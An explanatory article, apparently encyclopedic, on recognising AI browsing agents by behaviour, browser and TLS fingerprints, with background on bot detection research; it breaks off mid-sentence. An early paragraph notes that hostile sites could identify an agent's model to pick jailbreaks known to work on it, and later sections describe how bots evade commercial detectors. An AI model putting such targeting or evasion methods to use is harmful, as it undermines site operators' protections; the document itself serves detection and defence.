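# Behavioural fingerprinting of AI agents and its relation to bot detection and browser fingerprinting

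## Browsing agents and what a website can observe of them

Behavioural fingerprinting of AI agents means recognising an AI-driven visitor to a website by how it types, scrolls, points, clicks and pauses. These visitors are browsing agents, programs in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) operates a real web browser for a user. Some researchers call them web agents or browser agents. A person might ask one to book a flight or fill in a registration form, and it then opens the pages, reads them and uses the controls. Since 15 October 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT extension for Chrome has been able to send messages, fill in forms and download files in tabs the user already has open (Rijo, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, 2026).

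Website operators have several reasons for wanting to recognise these visitors. A ticket seller may welcome an agent that buys one seat but want to stop another that buys four hundred for resale. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) adds traffic statistics, server costs and new schemes that charge bots per page. AI bots of every kind make up 8.7% of HTML traffic, according to the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) points out that hostile sites can also benefit, because an attacker who knows which language model an agent uses can pick jailbreaks (inputs that make a model drop its safety rules) that already work on that model.

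### The agent loop

A browsing agent alternates between observing a page and acting on it. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for developers who connect Claude models to a browser, gives an example in which a user asks the model to open a documentation site and explain how to get started. The model cannot control the browser directly, so it returns a short structured request to load the address and then read the page. The developer's software does both and sends back a text list of the page's controls, each with a tag, such as ref_2 for the "Getting started" link and ref_3 for the search box. On its next turn, the model can request a click on ref_2. The software clicks and reports the result, and the cycle repeats until the model answers in ordinary text instead of requesting another action. An agent may also stop because it can make no further progress, according to *Atomicity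 for Agents* (2026).

The model can request several actions in one turn, such as clicking the search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. The software runs them in order and stops if one fails. The page therefore receives a quick run of events, followed by a pause while the results return to the model and it generates its next request. Scripted bots do not have this reason to pause, and people pause for other reasons.

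Lugoloobi and colleagues put the loop in symbols. At step $t$ the model receives an observation $s_t$ and produces an action $u_t$; the browser executes it, which yields the next observation $s_{t+1}$. Written out, a session of $T$ steps is a list of triples,

$$(s_1, u_1, d_1),\ (s_2, u_2, d_2),\ \dots,\ (s_T, u_T, d_T)$$

with $d_t$ standing for the gap in time between one action and the next. The site can log the actions and the times. It has no access to the user's instruction or to any text the model generates along the way.

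### Harness and model

The harness is the software around the model that shows it the page and turns its decisions into clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Most harnesses control the browser through an automation framework, a library such as Playwright, Puppeteer or Selenium. Others send commands to Chrome directly through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface built for debugging.

The harness affects what a website can observe, because the same decision by the model can produce different events on the page. Anthropic's tool has one operation that types a string at the cursor and another that sets a form field's value directly. In a sample program that OpenAI publishes for developers, the model enters the name Mira in a visitor-badge form through an operation called "type", but the code behind it calls a Playwright function that fills the whole field at once. Entering that name might therefore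 produce four keystrokes or none, depending on how the developer wrote the harness. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now recommends having the model write a short program, which can contain many actions, loops and conditions, and having the harness run it. During that turn, the agent is a scripted bot running a script that the model wrote a few seconds earlier.

The harness also determines what input the model receives. DOM-based agents receive text drawn from the Document Object Model, the browser's internal tree of the page. Many use the accessibility tree, a condensed relative of the DOM that browsers build for screen readers, which lists roles and labels such as "button, Search". This text takes far less computation to process than screenshots, one reason Playwright gives for using it in its toolkit for language models. Vision-based agents receive a screenshot and respond with coordinates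 to click, as in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, which works on a whole desktop. Hybrid agents receive both text and screenshots.

These designs can produce different behaviour on a website. An agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can choose a button lower down the page, while one reading the DOM may go straight to it, and may also read text that no human visitor would see, as Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Agent Are You?*. A person fills in a form one field at a time, but an agent with an accessibility snapshot can fill dozens of fields in a single bulk action, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025).

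The label "DOM-based" is best read as a description of one configuration of a product, not a permanent feature of it. Kang and colleagues classify the open-source agent Browser Use as DOM-based, while Lugoloobi and colleagues describe it as giving the model screenshots as well as HTML text. Anthropic's browser tool lets the model switch between element tags and coordinates within one task, and it lists elements outside the visible area only on request. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) runs the same tasks through a text harness and a screen-only harness, and even the text harness passes on only the visible, clickable elements.

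### Where the agent runs, and what it resembles

OpenAI's three browsing products illustrate the range of browsing agents. Its cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user's machine is off; it has its own sessions and does not use accounts signed in on the user's device, as OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app runs locally but keeps its own cookies and logins. The Chrome extension works in the user's existing profile, with its cookies, open tabs and signed-in sessions, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

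These three types of agent look different to a website. The cloud agent connects from someone else's computer and network, while the local agent uses the user's own connection. The extension agent also uses the user's connection, but it runs in the user's own browser, logged in as the user, so only its behaviour on the page is not the user's. Products also move between these categories quickly. Atlas, an AI browser that Wang and colleagues tested, was due to stop working on 9 August 2026 and have its functions moved to the desktop app and the extension, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

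*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from two older, simpler families of bots. HTTP scrapers such as cURL and Scrapy fetch the raw text of a page without running its scripts. Bots built on automation frameworks drive a real browser, so they run scripts, click and scroll, but they follow a fixed routine and tend to fail when a page presents something unexpected, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from machines).

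AI companies generate plenty of simpler traffic that does not come from browsing agents in the sense used here. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data, Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot builds a search index, and Perplexity-User fetches a page when someone asks Perplexity's chatbot a question. Fayolle and colleagues tested the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants but left them out of their study as trivial to detect, because they typically retrieved content with plain HTTP requests.

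### Four kinds of evidence

A website starts collecting evidence about a visitor before it serves any content. The visitor's IP address shows which network it comes from, such as a data centre or a home broadband provider. The client then starts the TLS handshake, which sets up an encrypted connection, by sending an unencrypted message called the Client Hello. This message lists the encryption methods, protocol versions and extensions the client supports. Its contents depend on the software that sent it, and a TLS fingerprint such as JA4 condenses them into a short code.

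Both signals describe the browser and its network connection more than whoever is using them. An agent that controls ordinary Chrome on a laptop sends Chrome's handshake from the laptop's address, and Fayolle and colleagues found that local agents frequently shared their most common JA4 code with browsers operated by people. Cloud agents stood out more, but their addresses can still mislead, because Browser Use's cloud service and Skyvern, another agent, route traffic through residential proxies, which give the visitor a household's address.

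HTTP headers are lines of text sent with each request. The User-Agent header names the browser and its version, and Sec-CH-UA gives similar information in a more structured form. The Sec-Fetch headers record how a request arose and what it is for, such as a page, an image or a script. A client can write anything in a header, so the useful evidence is often a contradiction. Kang and colleagues give the example of a request for an embedded image whose Sec-Fetch-Site value is "none", which means that no page caused the request. A page always causes the request for an embedded image, so no normal browser sends that combination. Some agents also declare their identity by signing their requests, which is separate from fingerprinting.

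Once the page has loaded, its scripts can read browser attributes such as screen size, fonts, plugins, time zone and number of processor cores, which together form the browser fingerprint. Wang and colleagues derived 418 features from such attributes. The attributes can be strong evidence of an agent when it runs on a fixed remote machine. In Wang and colleagues' study and one by Fayolle and colleagues, OpenAI's cloud-based ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, a core count that few home computers would report. An extension agent exposes the attributes of the user's own browser and computer, so they do not reveal it in this way.

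The last layer is behaviour, which reaches the site as DOM events. When a visitor presses a key, moves the pointer or scrolls, the browser sends an event to any script on the page listening for it, and the script can record the time and the element involved. When someone types in a text box, each letter normally produces a keydown, an input and a keyup event, and a change event follows when the visitor leaves the box. A program that sets the value directly may produce only the change event. An analyst can use these records to calculate how long each key stayed down, the gap between keys, the distance and duration of each scroll, and the inter-event interval, which is the time between any two consecutive recorded actions.

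A small script can collect behavioural evidence. The one Kang and colleagues wrote samples pointer movement at most once every 16 milliseconds, about the refresh interval of an ordinary screen. It sends its records mainly when the visitor leaves the page, so that its traffic does not contaminate the network evidence. But behavioural evidence depends on the visitor doing something. A page without a form yields no typing, and a visit that ends after one click yields almost nothing. HTTP scrapers run no scripts, so they leave no browser attributes or DOM events.

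### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Can a site detect AI agents?" may mean any of four things, and an answer to one is often no answer to the next.

Bot detection traditionally classifies a visitor as either human or bot. Agents complicate this because a person and an agent can share a session. In OpenAI's demonstration of a booking agent, the user can take control of the browser and then return it, in which case a single label for the whole visit would be wrong for part of it.

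One classification task is to identify the agent product, such as ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern or Claude for Chrome, each of which has its own harness. Kang and colleagues ran three open-source agents on the same language model so that any difference between them would come from the agent and not from the model.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to identify which model drives an agent by testing 14 models in the same harness. They assume that another method has already established that the visitor is an agent. In commercial products, the effects of the model and the harness are hard to separate because the company supplies both as a bundle, and an outside experimenter can seldom change one without the other.

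Tracking means recognising a visitor as the same individual as before, and most research on it concerns people. Kang and colleagues cite a two-year analysis of 150,000 users by Crichton and colleagues, who found browsing behaviour highly distinctive and stable over months. Tracking is less straightforward for agents. Thousands of customers may use identical copies of one cloud agent, which would make the product easy to recognise but the customer hard to single out. An extension agent may present the opposite problem, because the login cookie identifies the account at once but leaves open whether a person or a program is in control.

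### How researchers score the answers

Nearly all the studies train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled sessions and then assigns labels to sessions it has not seen. Take an invented test with 100 sessions from two agents and some people:

| True visitor | Labelled agent A | Labelled agent B | Labelled person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 15 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Agent B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
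| Person | 7 | 1 | 67 | 75 |

Precision is the share of a label's uses that are correct. The classifier used "agent A" 25 times and was right 15 times, so precision is 0.60. Recall is the share of a class that the classifier finds: 15 of the 20 real agent A sessions, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

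The same calculation gives about 0.91 for people and 0.25 for agent B. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, here 0.61, so it counts a rare class as heavily as a common one. Overall accuracy, the share of all sessions labelled correctly, is much higher, at 83%, because most sessions come from people, who are easy to identify.

Precision also depends on the mix of visitors, so a laboratory figure may not hold on a live site. On a site with 10,000 visits, 100 of them by agent A and the rest by people, the same classifier with the same error rates would catch 75 of the agent's visits and wrongly flag 924 human ones. Its precision would drop from 0.60 to under 0.08.

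All of this assumes closed-set identification, where every visitor belongs to one of the classes the classifier has learned. New agents keep appearing on the open web, and a closed-set classifier will assign each one to the known class it most resembles. Open-set identification also requires detecting visitors that belong to none of the known classes. Lugoloobi and colleagues test this by leaving one agent at a time out of the training data and checking whether its sessions look unfamiliar. They measure performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown session gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

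## Browser and network fingerprinting before AI agents

Websites usually recognise a returning visitor by a cookie, a small piece of text that the browser stores and sends back on each visit. Browser fingerprinting began as a way to recognise visitors who delete or block cookies. A site reads enough attributes of the browser and device to distinguish that browser from others, without storing anything on the user's computer. Companies that sell bot detection later adopted many of the same measurements to tell automated visitors from human ones.

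### Panopticlick and bits of information

In *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?*, Eckersley (2010) measured how well browser fingerprinting works. At the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, he opened Panopticlick, a website where people could test their own browsers. It received 1,043,426 hits in under three weeks, which he reduced to 470,161 browsers by removing repeat visits. The fingerprint had eight parts: the user agent, HTTP Accept headers, screen resolution, time zone, plugins, fonts and two tests of whether the browser accepted cookies or similar storage. This fingerprint was unique in the sample for 83.6% of browsers, and for 94.2% of those with Flash or Java, add-ons that could reveal the installed fonts.

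Eckersley expressed the result in bits. If a fraction $P$ of browsers has a certain value, the surprisal of that value is

$$I = -\log_2 P$$

A value that 1 browser in 1,024 has therefore carries 10 bits, because 1,024 is $2^{10}$. Each bit halves the number of browsers the visitor could be, so 10 bits cut a million candidates to about a thousand. Common values carry little information, and a time zone that a quarter of visitors share is worth only 2 bits. The entropy of an attribute is its average surprisal over all browsers, where $f_n$ runs through the possible values:

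$$H = -\sum_n P(f_n)\,\log_2 P(f_n)$$

The whole Panopticlick fingerprint had an entropy of at least 18.1 bits. Eckersley calculated that a browser picked at random would, at best, share its fingerprint with one in 286,777 other browsers. The 18.1-bit estimate is a lower bound partly because a sample of 470,161 browsers can show at most $\log_2 470{,}161 \approx 18.8$ bits, even if every fingerprint is unique.

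Bits from two attributes add up only if the attributes are statistically independent. Suppose that 1 browser in 1,024 has a certain font list (10 bits) and 1 in 32 has a certain time zone (5 bits). If fonts have nothing to do with time zones, 1 browser in 32,768 has both, and the pair carries 15 bits. But suppose the font list comes with the Japanese edition of an operating system, and everyone who has it is also in the Japanese time zone. Then 1 browser in 1,024 still has both, and the time zone adds nothing. The general rule uses the probability of $b$ among browsers that already have $a$:

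$$I(a,b) = -\log_2 P(a) - \log_2 P(b \mid a)$$

Panopticlick's attributes were far from independent. Its figures for single attributes, which Mozilla copied onto its wiki, were 15.4 bits for plugins, 13.9 for fonts, 10.0 for the user agent and smaller amounts for the other five. They sum to 55.7 bits, about three times the 18.1 bits of the whole fingerprint. Part of the excess is information counted twice, since the user agent names the operating system, which also affects the fonts. Some of the rest arises because the sample was too small to show more than 18.8 bits.

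Panopticlick's 83.6% uniqueness rate does not apply to browsers in general. The site attracted people who cared about privacy, and uniqueness also depends on how many fingerprints are compared. *Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix et al., 2018) analysed 2,067,942 fingerprints from one of the 15 most popular French websites. Only 33.6% were unique, as *Fp-Scanner* (Vastel et al., 2018) noted.

### How long a fingerprint lasts

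A unique fingerprint is of little use for tracking if it soon changes. Eckersley found that 37.4% of the 8,833 users who accepted cookies and returned over a period of more than a day had changed their fingerprint at least once. He thought this might be an overestimate, because the site told people how identifiable they were, which encouraged them to alter their settings. Even so, a simple program could usually match a changed fingerprint to the old one, and 99.1% of the matches it made were correct.

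*FP-STALKER* (2018), by Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, examined how long a browser can be tracked as its fingerprint changes. The researchers used 98,598 fingerprints from 1,905 browsers, collected over two years through two browser extensions. Their algorithm either matches each new fingerprint to a browser already seen or classifies it as coming from a new one. It can do this because many changes are predictable. Version numbers go up with each update, for example, and the operating system seldom changes. One variant used hand-written rules, and another combined rules with machine learning. The researchers could track a browser for 54.48 days on average, and 26% of browsers for more than 100 days. The sample is small, and people who install a fingerprinting extension may not be typical users.

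### Telltale attributes

An attribute that appears only in automated browsers is good evidence of a bot, even if thousands of bots share it and it cannot single out one browser. The best-known example is navigator.webdriver, a property that Chrome and Firefox set to true when an automation framework controls them. Selenium also added its own properties to the page, such as \_\_webdriver\_script\_fn. PhantomJS, an early headless browser (one that runs without a visible window), left a variable called \_phantom.

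In *FP-CRAWLERS*, Vastel, Rudametkin and colleagues (2020) measured how many websites looked for such signs. In December 2018 they sent two crawlers to the 10,000 most popular sites. One identified itself as headless Chrome, and the other sent the user agent of ordinary Chrome. By comparing screenshots, they found 291 sites that blocked crawlers. Of these, 93 (32%) ran a script that read at least a dozen fingerprint attributes as well as a crawler-specific one. Four companies had written more than 90% of the scripts. Blocking appears to have grown since then. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) found that 15.2% of 10,000 popular sites blocked headless Chromium, compared with 2.9% in the 2018 crawl, though the two studies used different site lists and crawlers.

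Telltale attributes are easy to remove, and they also go out of date. In *Web Runner 2049* (2020), Amin Azad, Starov and colleagues tried commercial detectors' checks on their own copies of Selenium and found that most no longer worked on recent versions, although the check for navigator.webdriver still did.

### Combinations that should not exist

Dependence between browser attributes makes it harder to add up their bits of identifying information, but it makes a false fingerprint easier to catch. If a quarter of browsers were on iPhones (2 bits), half had Flash (1 bit), and the two attributes were independent, one browser in eight would be an iPhone with Flash (3 bits). But iPhones did not support Flash, so the combination should never have occurred. Eckersley found 378 browsers in his data that sent an iPhone user agent and had Flash installed. Another 72 identified themselves as Firefox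 but supported an Internet Explorer storage feature.

Fp-Scanner turned mismatches like these into a systematic set of tests. It targeted privacy tools, many of which change attributes such as the user agent to avoid tracking. Vastel and colleagues grouped the tests by operating system, browser, device and canvas, a browser feature for drawing images whose exact pixels depend on the device. To check the operating system, the scanner first compares the User-Agent header with the value that JavaScript returns, because crude tools change only the header. It then checks a table of values permitted for the named system, such as the platform Win32 or Win64 for Windows 10 and MacIntel for macOS. It also checks the name of the graphics renderer, which at the time usually contained "ANGLE" on Windows and "Mesa" or "Gallium" on Linux. Values can be consistent without being identical, since a genuine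 Windows browser could have "WOW64" in its user agent and Win32 as its platform.

The scanner detected every existing tool the team tested (seven, according to Vastel's 2019 doctoral thesis) and could recover the true browser or operating system behind an altered fingerprint. A user who installs one of these tools to blend in may therefore stand out more, though the team questioned whether that always makes the user easier to track.

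Commercial bot detectors also checked whether a browser's attributes matched its user agent. One script analysed in FP-Crawlers converted JavaScript's built-in eval function to a string and measured its length. The length was 33 characters in Chrome, 37 in Firefox and Safari, and 39 in Internet Explorer, so a browser that returned 33 but had a Firefox user agent was really Chromium-based. FP-Crawlers concluded that such checks were good at detecting crawlers, but that an attacker who knew which attributes a detector collected could evade it with little effort.

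### Fingerprinting the TLS handshake

A page's scripts cannot examine a client that does not run them, and a bot's author can change the values those scripts read. The TLS handshake provides evidence from outside the page. Fayolle and colleagues explain that the items in its Client Hello message and their order both help identify the client's software.

JA3, which engineers at Salesforce published in 2017, takes five fields from the message: the TLS version, the cipher suites (the encryption methods on offer), the extensions, the elliptic curves and the formats for points on those curves. It writes them as numbers, in the order in which the client sent them, with commas between fields. A shortened example looks like this:

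`771,4865-4866,0-10-11-43-51,29-23,0`

Here 771 is the version, 4865 and 4866 are two cipher suites, the next five numbers are extensions, 29 and 23 are curves, and the final 0 is a point format. The MD5 hash function then turns the string into a 32-character code. Clients with the same string get the same code, but changing or moving a single number produces an entirely different one.

This sensitivity to order became a problem in early 2023, when Chrome began sending its TLS extensions in random order. The same copy of Chrome then produced a new JA3 code on almost every connection. JA4, which the security company FoxIO released later that year, solves this by sorting the lists before hashing them. A JA4 code has three parts, the first of which is readable. In t13d1516h2, for example, "t" means a TCP connection, "13" is TLS 1.3, "d" means that the client named the domain it wanted, "15"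 and "16" are the numbers of cipher suites and extensions, and "h2" is the client's preferred web protocol, HTTP/2. The second part is the first 12 characters of a SHA-256 hash of the sorted cipher suites. The third is a hash, shortened in the same way, of the sorted extensions followed by the signature algorithms in their original order. JA3 and JA4 both ignore the random placeholder values that Chrome inserts in its lists.

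A TLS fingerprint is a poor way to track a person, because everyone with the same release of Chrome may share it. Bot detectors use it as another consistency check. A Python script can send Chrome's User-Agent header, but its TLS handshake will still match Python's library unless its author has also copied Chrome's. A bot that drives a real copy of Chrome passes this check, as do many local browsing agents.

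### Tests of commercial detectors

Many websites leave bot detection to specialist companies, which combine browser fingerprints with other evidence and return a risk score or a decision. Amin Azad and colleagues examined 15 of these services. Fourteen used fingerprinting scripts, while Cloudflare relied mostly on IP reputation, firewall rules and request limits. The team then tested some of the services by running bots on its own website and on ten client sites per service. The bots tried to copy 1,000 pages, log in to the team's accounts from an unfamiliar location, and guess a password 1,000 times.

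Over 75% of the protected sites stopped basic bots, which used Python scripts or PhantomJS. Two less common tools, Safari controlled through Apple's scripting language and Chrome on an Android phone, got past the protection of up to 82% of sites. One service gave PhantomJS the maximum risk score of 100, Selenium between 70 and 88, and the automated Safari only 17, although nobody had ever logged in to that account from an Apple device. On the researchers' own site, another service stopped a Selenium-controlled Chrome before it copied any pages but let Safari copy all 1,000.

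The researchers had chosen Safari and Android because attackers seldom used them, so these services were probably better at recognising familiar bots than automation in general. PhantomJS did worse than plain Python scripts, which cannot run JavaScript. The team suspected that the services had become good at detecting PhantomJS because attackers had abused it for years. Network location mattered less than the team had expected, with some exceptions. Against one service, most of the bots copied 1,000 pages when run from a university address, but none copied more than 24 when run from a cloud provider.

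These results depend on how well the researchers built their bots. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead bought "realistic" traffic from 20 sellers on an online marketplace between September and November 2023. Dishonest publishers use such traffic to inflate their advertising views. Each seller got a different secret address on a honey site, so the researchers knew who had sent each of the 507,080 requests. Of the two commercial detectors on the site, DataDome missed 44.56% of the requests and BotD missed 52.93% (the paper's abstract swaps the two figures), although the companies advertised accuracies of 99% and 99.5%. The share that got past DataDome ranged from 2.56% for one seller to 97.12% for another. All the sellers promised traffic that would pass as human, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary bots.

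Some successful bots exploited narrow gaps in detection. For example, a browser with any common PDF plugin was almost certain to get past BotD. But the altered fingerprints were often inconsistent. Requests with an iPhone user agent had 83 different screen resolutions, while real iPhones came in only 12. One seller promised European visitors, and 99.83% of its requests came from European IP addresses, but only 56% had a matching browser time zone.

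Earlier researchers had mostly written consistency rules by hand, but Venugopalan and colleagues partly automated the search for them. For a pair of related attributes, such as device model and maximum number of touch points, they count how many different values of one occur with each value of the other. A real iPhone supports five simultaneous touches, so an "iPhone" that appears in the data with many different limits is suspicious. They then pick out the impossible combinations of values and turn them into rules. They call a conflict within one request spatial and a conflict between requests temporal, as when the same cookie returns with a different number of processor cores. The table gives the share of bot requests that each detector caught, alone and with the rules.

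| | DataDome | BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 55.44% | 47.07% |
| With temporal rules | 56.53% | 48.09% |
| With spatial rules | 76.04% | 70.33% |
| With both | 76.88% | 70.86% |

Together, the rules reduced evasion of DataDome by 48.11% and of BotD by 44.95%, and nearly all the gain came from the spatial rules. When the team derived the rules from 80% of the requests and tested them on the remaining 20%, detection fell by less than half a percentage point. Both sets of requests came from the same 20 sellers, so this is weak evidence of how well the rules would detect unfamiliar bots.

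The rules also wrongly flagged 3.16% of 2,206 requests from students whom the team had invited to visit the site from its university. They flagged every request from the Tor browser too, because Tor routes traffic through other people's computers, so the IP address no longer matches the browser's time zone. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest showing a CAPTCHA in such cases instead of blocking the visitor. They expected bots to keep struggling to make so many related attributes consistent. In line with this, Fayolle and colleagues found in 2026 that stealth features often made browsing agents easier to detect.

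### What makes an attribute useful

Tracking works best with values that are unique to one person's browser and stay the same over time. Changing a single attribute can break the link between two visits, so users may benefit even if they disguise only some attributes. Venugopalan and colleagues point out that avoiding bot detection is harder, because one implausible combination of attributes can reveal a bot however many other attributes it has changed.

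Identifying an agent product requires values that its sessions share and other visitors lack, and surprisal does not measure this. Suppose an agent's browser adds fresh random noise to the canvas on every visit. Each canvas value is then unique and carries many bits, but no two sessions of the product have the same one. A better measure of a value $v$ is the ratio

$$\frac{P(v \mid \text{product})}{P(v \mid \text{other visitors})}$$

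Suppose 90% of a product's sessions have a certain combination of screen size and core count, and 1 in 1,000 other visits do. The combination is then 900 times as common in the product's sessions as in other visits. Even if the product makes up 1% of the site's traffic, about 90% of the visits with that combination come from it.

Such a combination can be plausible. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores, which is unusual, but a remote machine can have 13 cores, so a consistency check may find nothing wrong. The value identifies the product only while OpenAI keeps that configuration and few other visitors have it.

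## Detecting bots by behaviour before AI agents

A bot can copy every attribute of an ordinary browser and still behave unlike a person. Researchers first looked for such behaviour in server logs, which most websites already keep. Later they added scripts that record mouse and keyboard events on each page.

### Server logs

A web server normally writes one line to its log for each request, with the visitor's IP address, the time, the file requested, the size of the reply and a status code such as 404 for a missing page. An analyst groups these lines into sessions and calculates features for each one. *Detection of Advanced Web Bots* (Iliou, Kostoulas and colleagues, 2021) uses 19 such features from earlier research and treats a session as over after 30 minutes without a request.

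One of these features is browsing speed, the number of pages requested divided by the length of the session in seconds. Another is the standard deviation of the time between requests, which measures regularity and is zero for a bot that requests a page exactly every two seconds.

Other features describe what the visitor fetches. When a person opens an article with 20 pictures, the browser requests all 20 automatically, so most requests in the session are for images. A scraper that collects only the text requests one file, and none of its requests are for images. Crawlers also tend to request robots.txt, a file of instructions for bots that people have little reason to open.

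The order of pages matters too. Iliou and colleagues counted how often an address contained the previous one, as when /shoes/boots follows /shoes. They also measured how much page depth varied, defining depth as the number of slashes in the address. A crawler that works through a whole site usually differs on both measures from someone who arrives from a search engine, reads two pages and leaves.

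In *Web Robot Detection Techniques*, Doran and Gokhale (2011) sorted existing techniques into four categories and found no consensus on which technique, or even which category, worked best in practice. Doran and Gokhale (2016) listed approaches including searching logs for telltale text, comparing traffic statistics, machine learning and changing the website's own software. In *Detecting Web Robots Using Resource Request Patterns* (2012), they argued that people and robots differ in the resources they request, and that this difference would last as robots evolved.

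That difference is much weaker for a bot that drives a real browser, because the browser fetches the images for it. In *Towards a framework for detecting advanced Web bots* (2019), Iliou's team used logs alone to detect bots that did not hide, with a balanced accuracy above 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bots caught and the share of people correctly passed, so guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy fell to about 55% for bots with a browser's fingerprint, some of which also imitated human browsing.

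### Evidence from the page

In *Securing Web Service by Automatic Robot Detection* (2006), Park, Pai and colleagues treated detection as a kind of Turing test, in which the site infers from a visitor's browsing whether they are human. They counted mouse or keyboard activity as evidence of a person, and classed a visitor who produced neither as a bot. Bot authors could defeat this check by generating a few fake events, so researchers began to examine the shape and timing of the events. They used measures from biometrics, which had been used to recognise individual people by their typing and mouse movement.

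A script records a pointer movement as a list of points $(x_i, y_i, t_i)$, with $i$ running from 1 to $n$. The length of each small step is

$$s_i = \sqrt{(x_{i+1}-x_i)^2 + (y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}$$

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance from start to finish, divided by the distance the pointer actually travelled:

$$E = \frac{\sqrt{(x_n-x_1)^2 + (y_n-y_1)^2}}{\sum_i s_i}$$

If the pointer ends 300 pixels to the right of its starting point and 400 below it, the straight-line distance is 500 pixels. If it travelled 625 pixels to get there, the efficiency is 500/625, or 0.8. A perfectly straight movement has an efficiency of 1.

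Curvature measures how sharply the path bends at each point. If $\Delta\theta_i$ is the angle in radians between one step and the next, then

$$\kappa_i = \frac{|\Delta\theta_i|}{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_i + s_{i+1})}$$

A straight line has a curvature of 0, and a circle with a radius of 200 pixels has a curvature of about 1/200. Curvature can distinguish movements that efficiency cannot, such as a long, gentle arc and a straight path with a small hook beside the button.

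The speed profile is the sequence of speeds $v_i = s_i/(t_{i+1}-t_i)$ over the movement. A simple bot that moves at a constant speed has a flat profile. A person's profile rises to a peak, then falls, often with smaller bumps near the end.

### Why human movement has this shape

People take longer to reach targets that are small or far away. The psychologist Paul Fitts expressed this in 1954 in a formula now known as Fitts's law:

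$$T = a + b\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{2D}{W}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the movement time, $D$ is the distance to the centre of the target and $W$ is the target's width. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the person and the device. Suppose $a$ is 0.1 seconds, $b$ is 0.15 seconds, and a button 50 pixels wide is 800 pixels away. Then $2D/W$ is 32, its base-2 logarithm is 5, and the movement takes $0.1 + 5 \times 0.15 = 0.85$ seconds. Halving the button's width adds another 0.15 seconds. A bot that moves at a constant 1,500 pixels per second takes 0.53 seconds for either button.

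One explanation for the logarithm is that people approach a target in several strokes. If each stroke covered half the remaining distance, the pointer would be 400 pixels from the centre of the button after one stroke, then 200, 100, 50 and finally 25, which is the button's edge. Those five strokes match the value of the logarithm. Real movements usually have fewer strokes. A large, fast one covers most of the distance, and one or two small, slow ones correct the error. Fast movements are imprecise, and a person needs time to see the error and respond to it.

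Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020), in *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*, built a bot detector on a mathematical model of these strokes. In the model, the speed of stroke $i$ follows a lognormal curve:

$$v_i(t) = \frac{D_i}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_i\,(t-t_{0i})}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ln(t-t_{0i})-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

$D_i$ is the distance the stroke covers, $t_{0i}$ is its starting time, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ set its delay and spread. The curve climbs quickly and falls more slowly, and adding up the curves for all the strokes gives the speed profile of the whole movement. When the team fitted the model to an artificial straight-line movement, the curves were wider and more symmetrical than those of a human movement.

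### Keystroke timing

A script can record the time $d_k$ at which a visitor presses key $k$ and the time $r_k$ at which the visitor releases it. Three measures follow:

$$\text{hold time} = r_k - d_k$$
$$\text{press-to-press time} = d_{k+1} - d_k$$
$$\text{release-to-press time} = d_{k+1} - r_k$$

Researchers use "time between keys" for either press-to-press time or release-to-press time, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. Two keys overlap when the release-to-press time is negative. If someone presses T at 0 milliseconds, presses H at 90 and releases T at 110, the hold time for T is 110 milliseconds, the press-to-press time is 90 and the release-to-press time is −20. Fast typists often overlap keys because they press them with different fingers. A program that releases each key before pressing the next produces no overlaps.

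An attacker can copy the averages of human typing. In *Keystroke-Dynamics Authentication Against Synthetic Forgeries*, Stefan and Yao tested detection against this kind of attack by simulating attackers who drew random values from a pool of typing data. Their system withstood these forgeries, but they tested it with only 20 users.

### Bots that post comments

In *Blog or block*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2013) applied mouse and keystroke measures to bots that post spam comments on blogs. They recorded 1,078 signed-in members of a busy blog site during several two-hour periods on one day. Moderators had screened the members' registrations, so the team could be fairly confident that the members were human.

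The researchers ran three kinds of bot themselves. The simplest sent a completed form straight to the server without opening a browser, so it produced no events and was trivial to detect. The second, which they called a human mimic bot, used a scripting tool to move the pointer and press keys, with speeds and delays that the researchers varied. The third replayed recordings of a person filling in the form. The data consisted of 207 hours of human activity, 30 hours of mimic bot activity and 2 hours of replay.

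The mimic bots moved the pointer faster and in straighter lines than people did. Their pointer speed averaged 1,521 pixels per second, compared with 427 for people, and 59% of their movements had a path efficiency above 0.94, compared with 29% of human movements. About 21% of the bots' press-to-press times were under 0.05 seconds, compared with 6% of people's. The bots' times also clustered at 0.05 and 0.25 seconds, which suggests that some bots used a timer.

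Chu and colleagues also measured timing entropy, which is how hard it is to predict the next interval between events from the earlier ones. They sorted the intervals into bins and estimated

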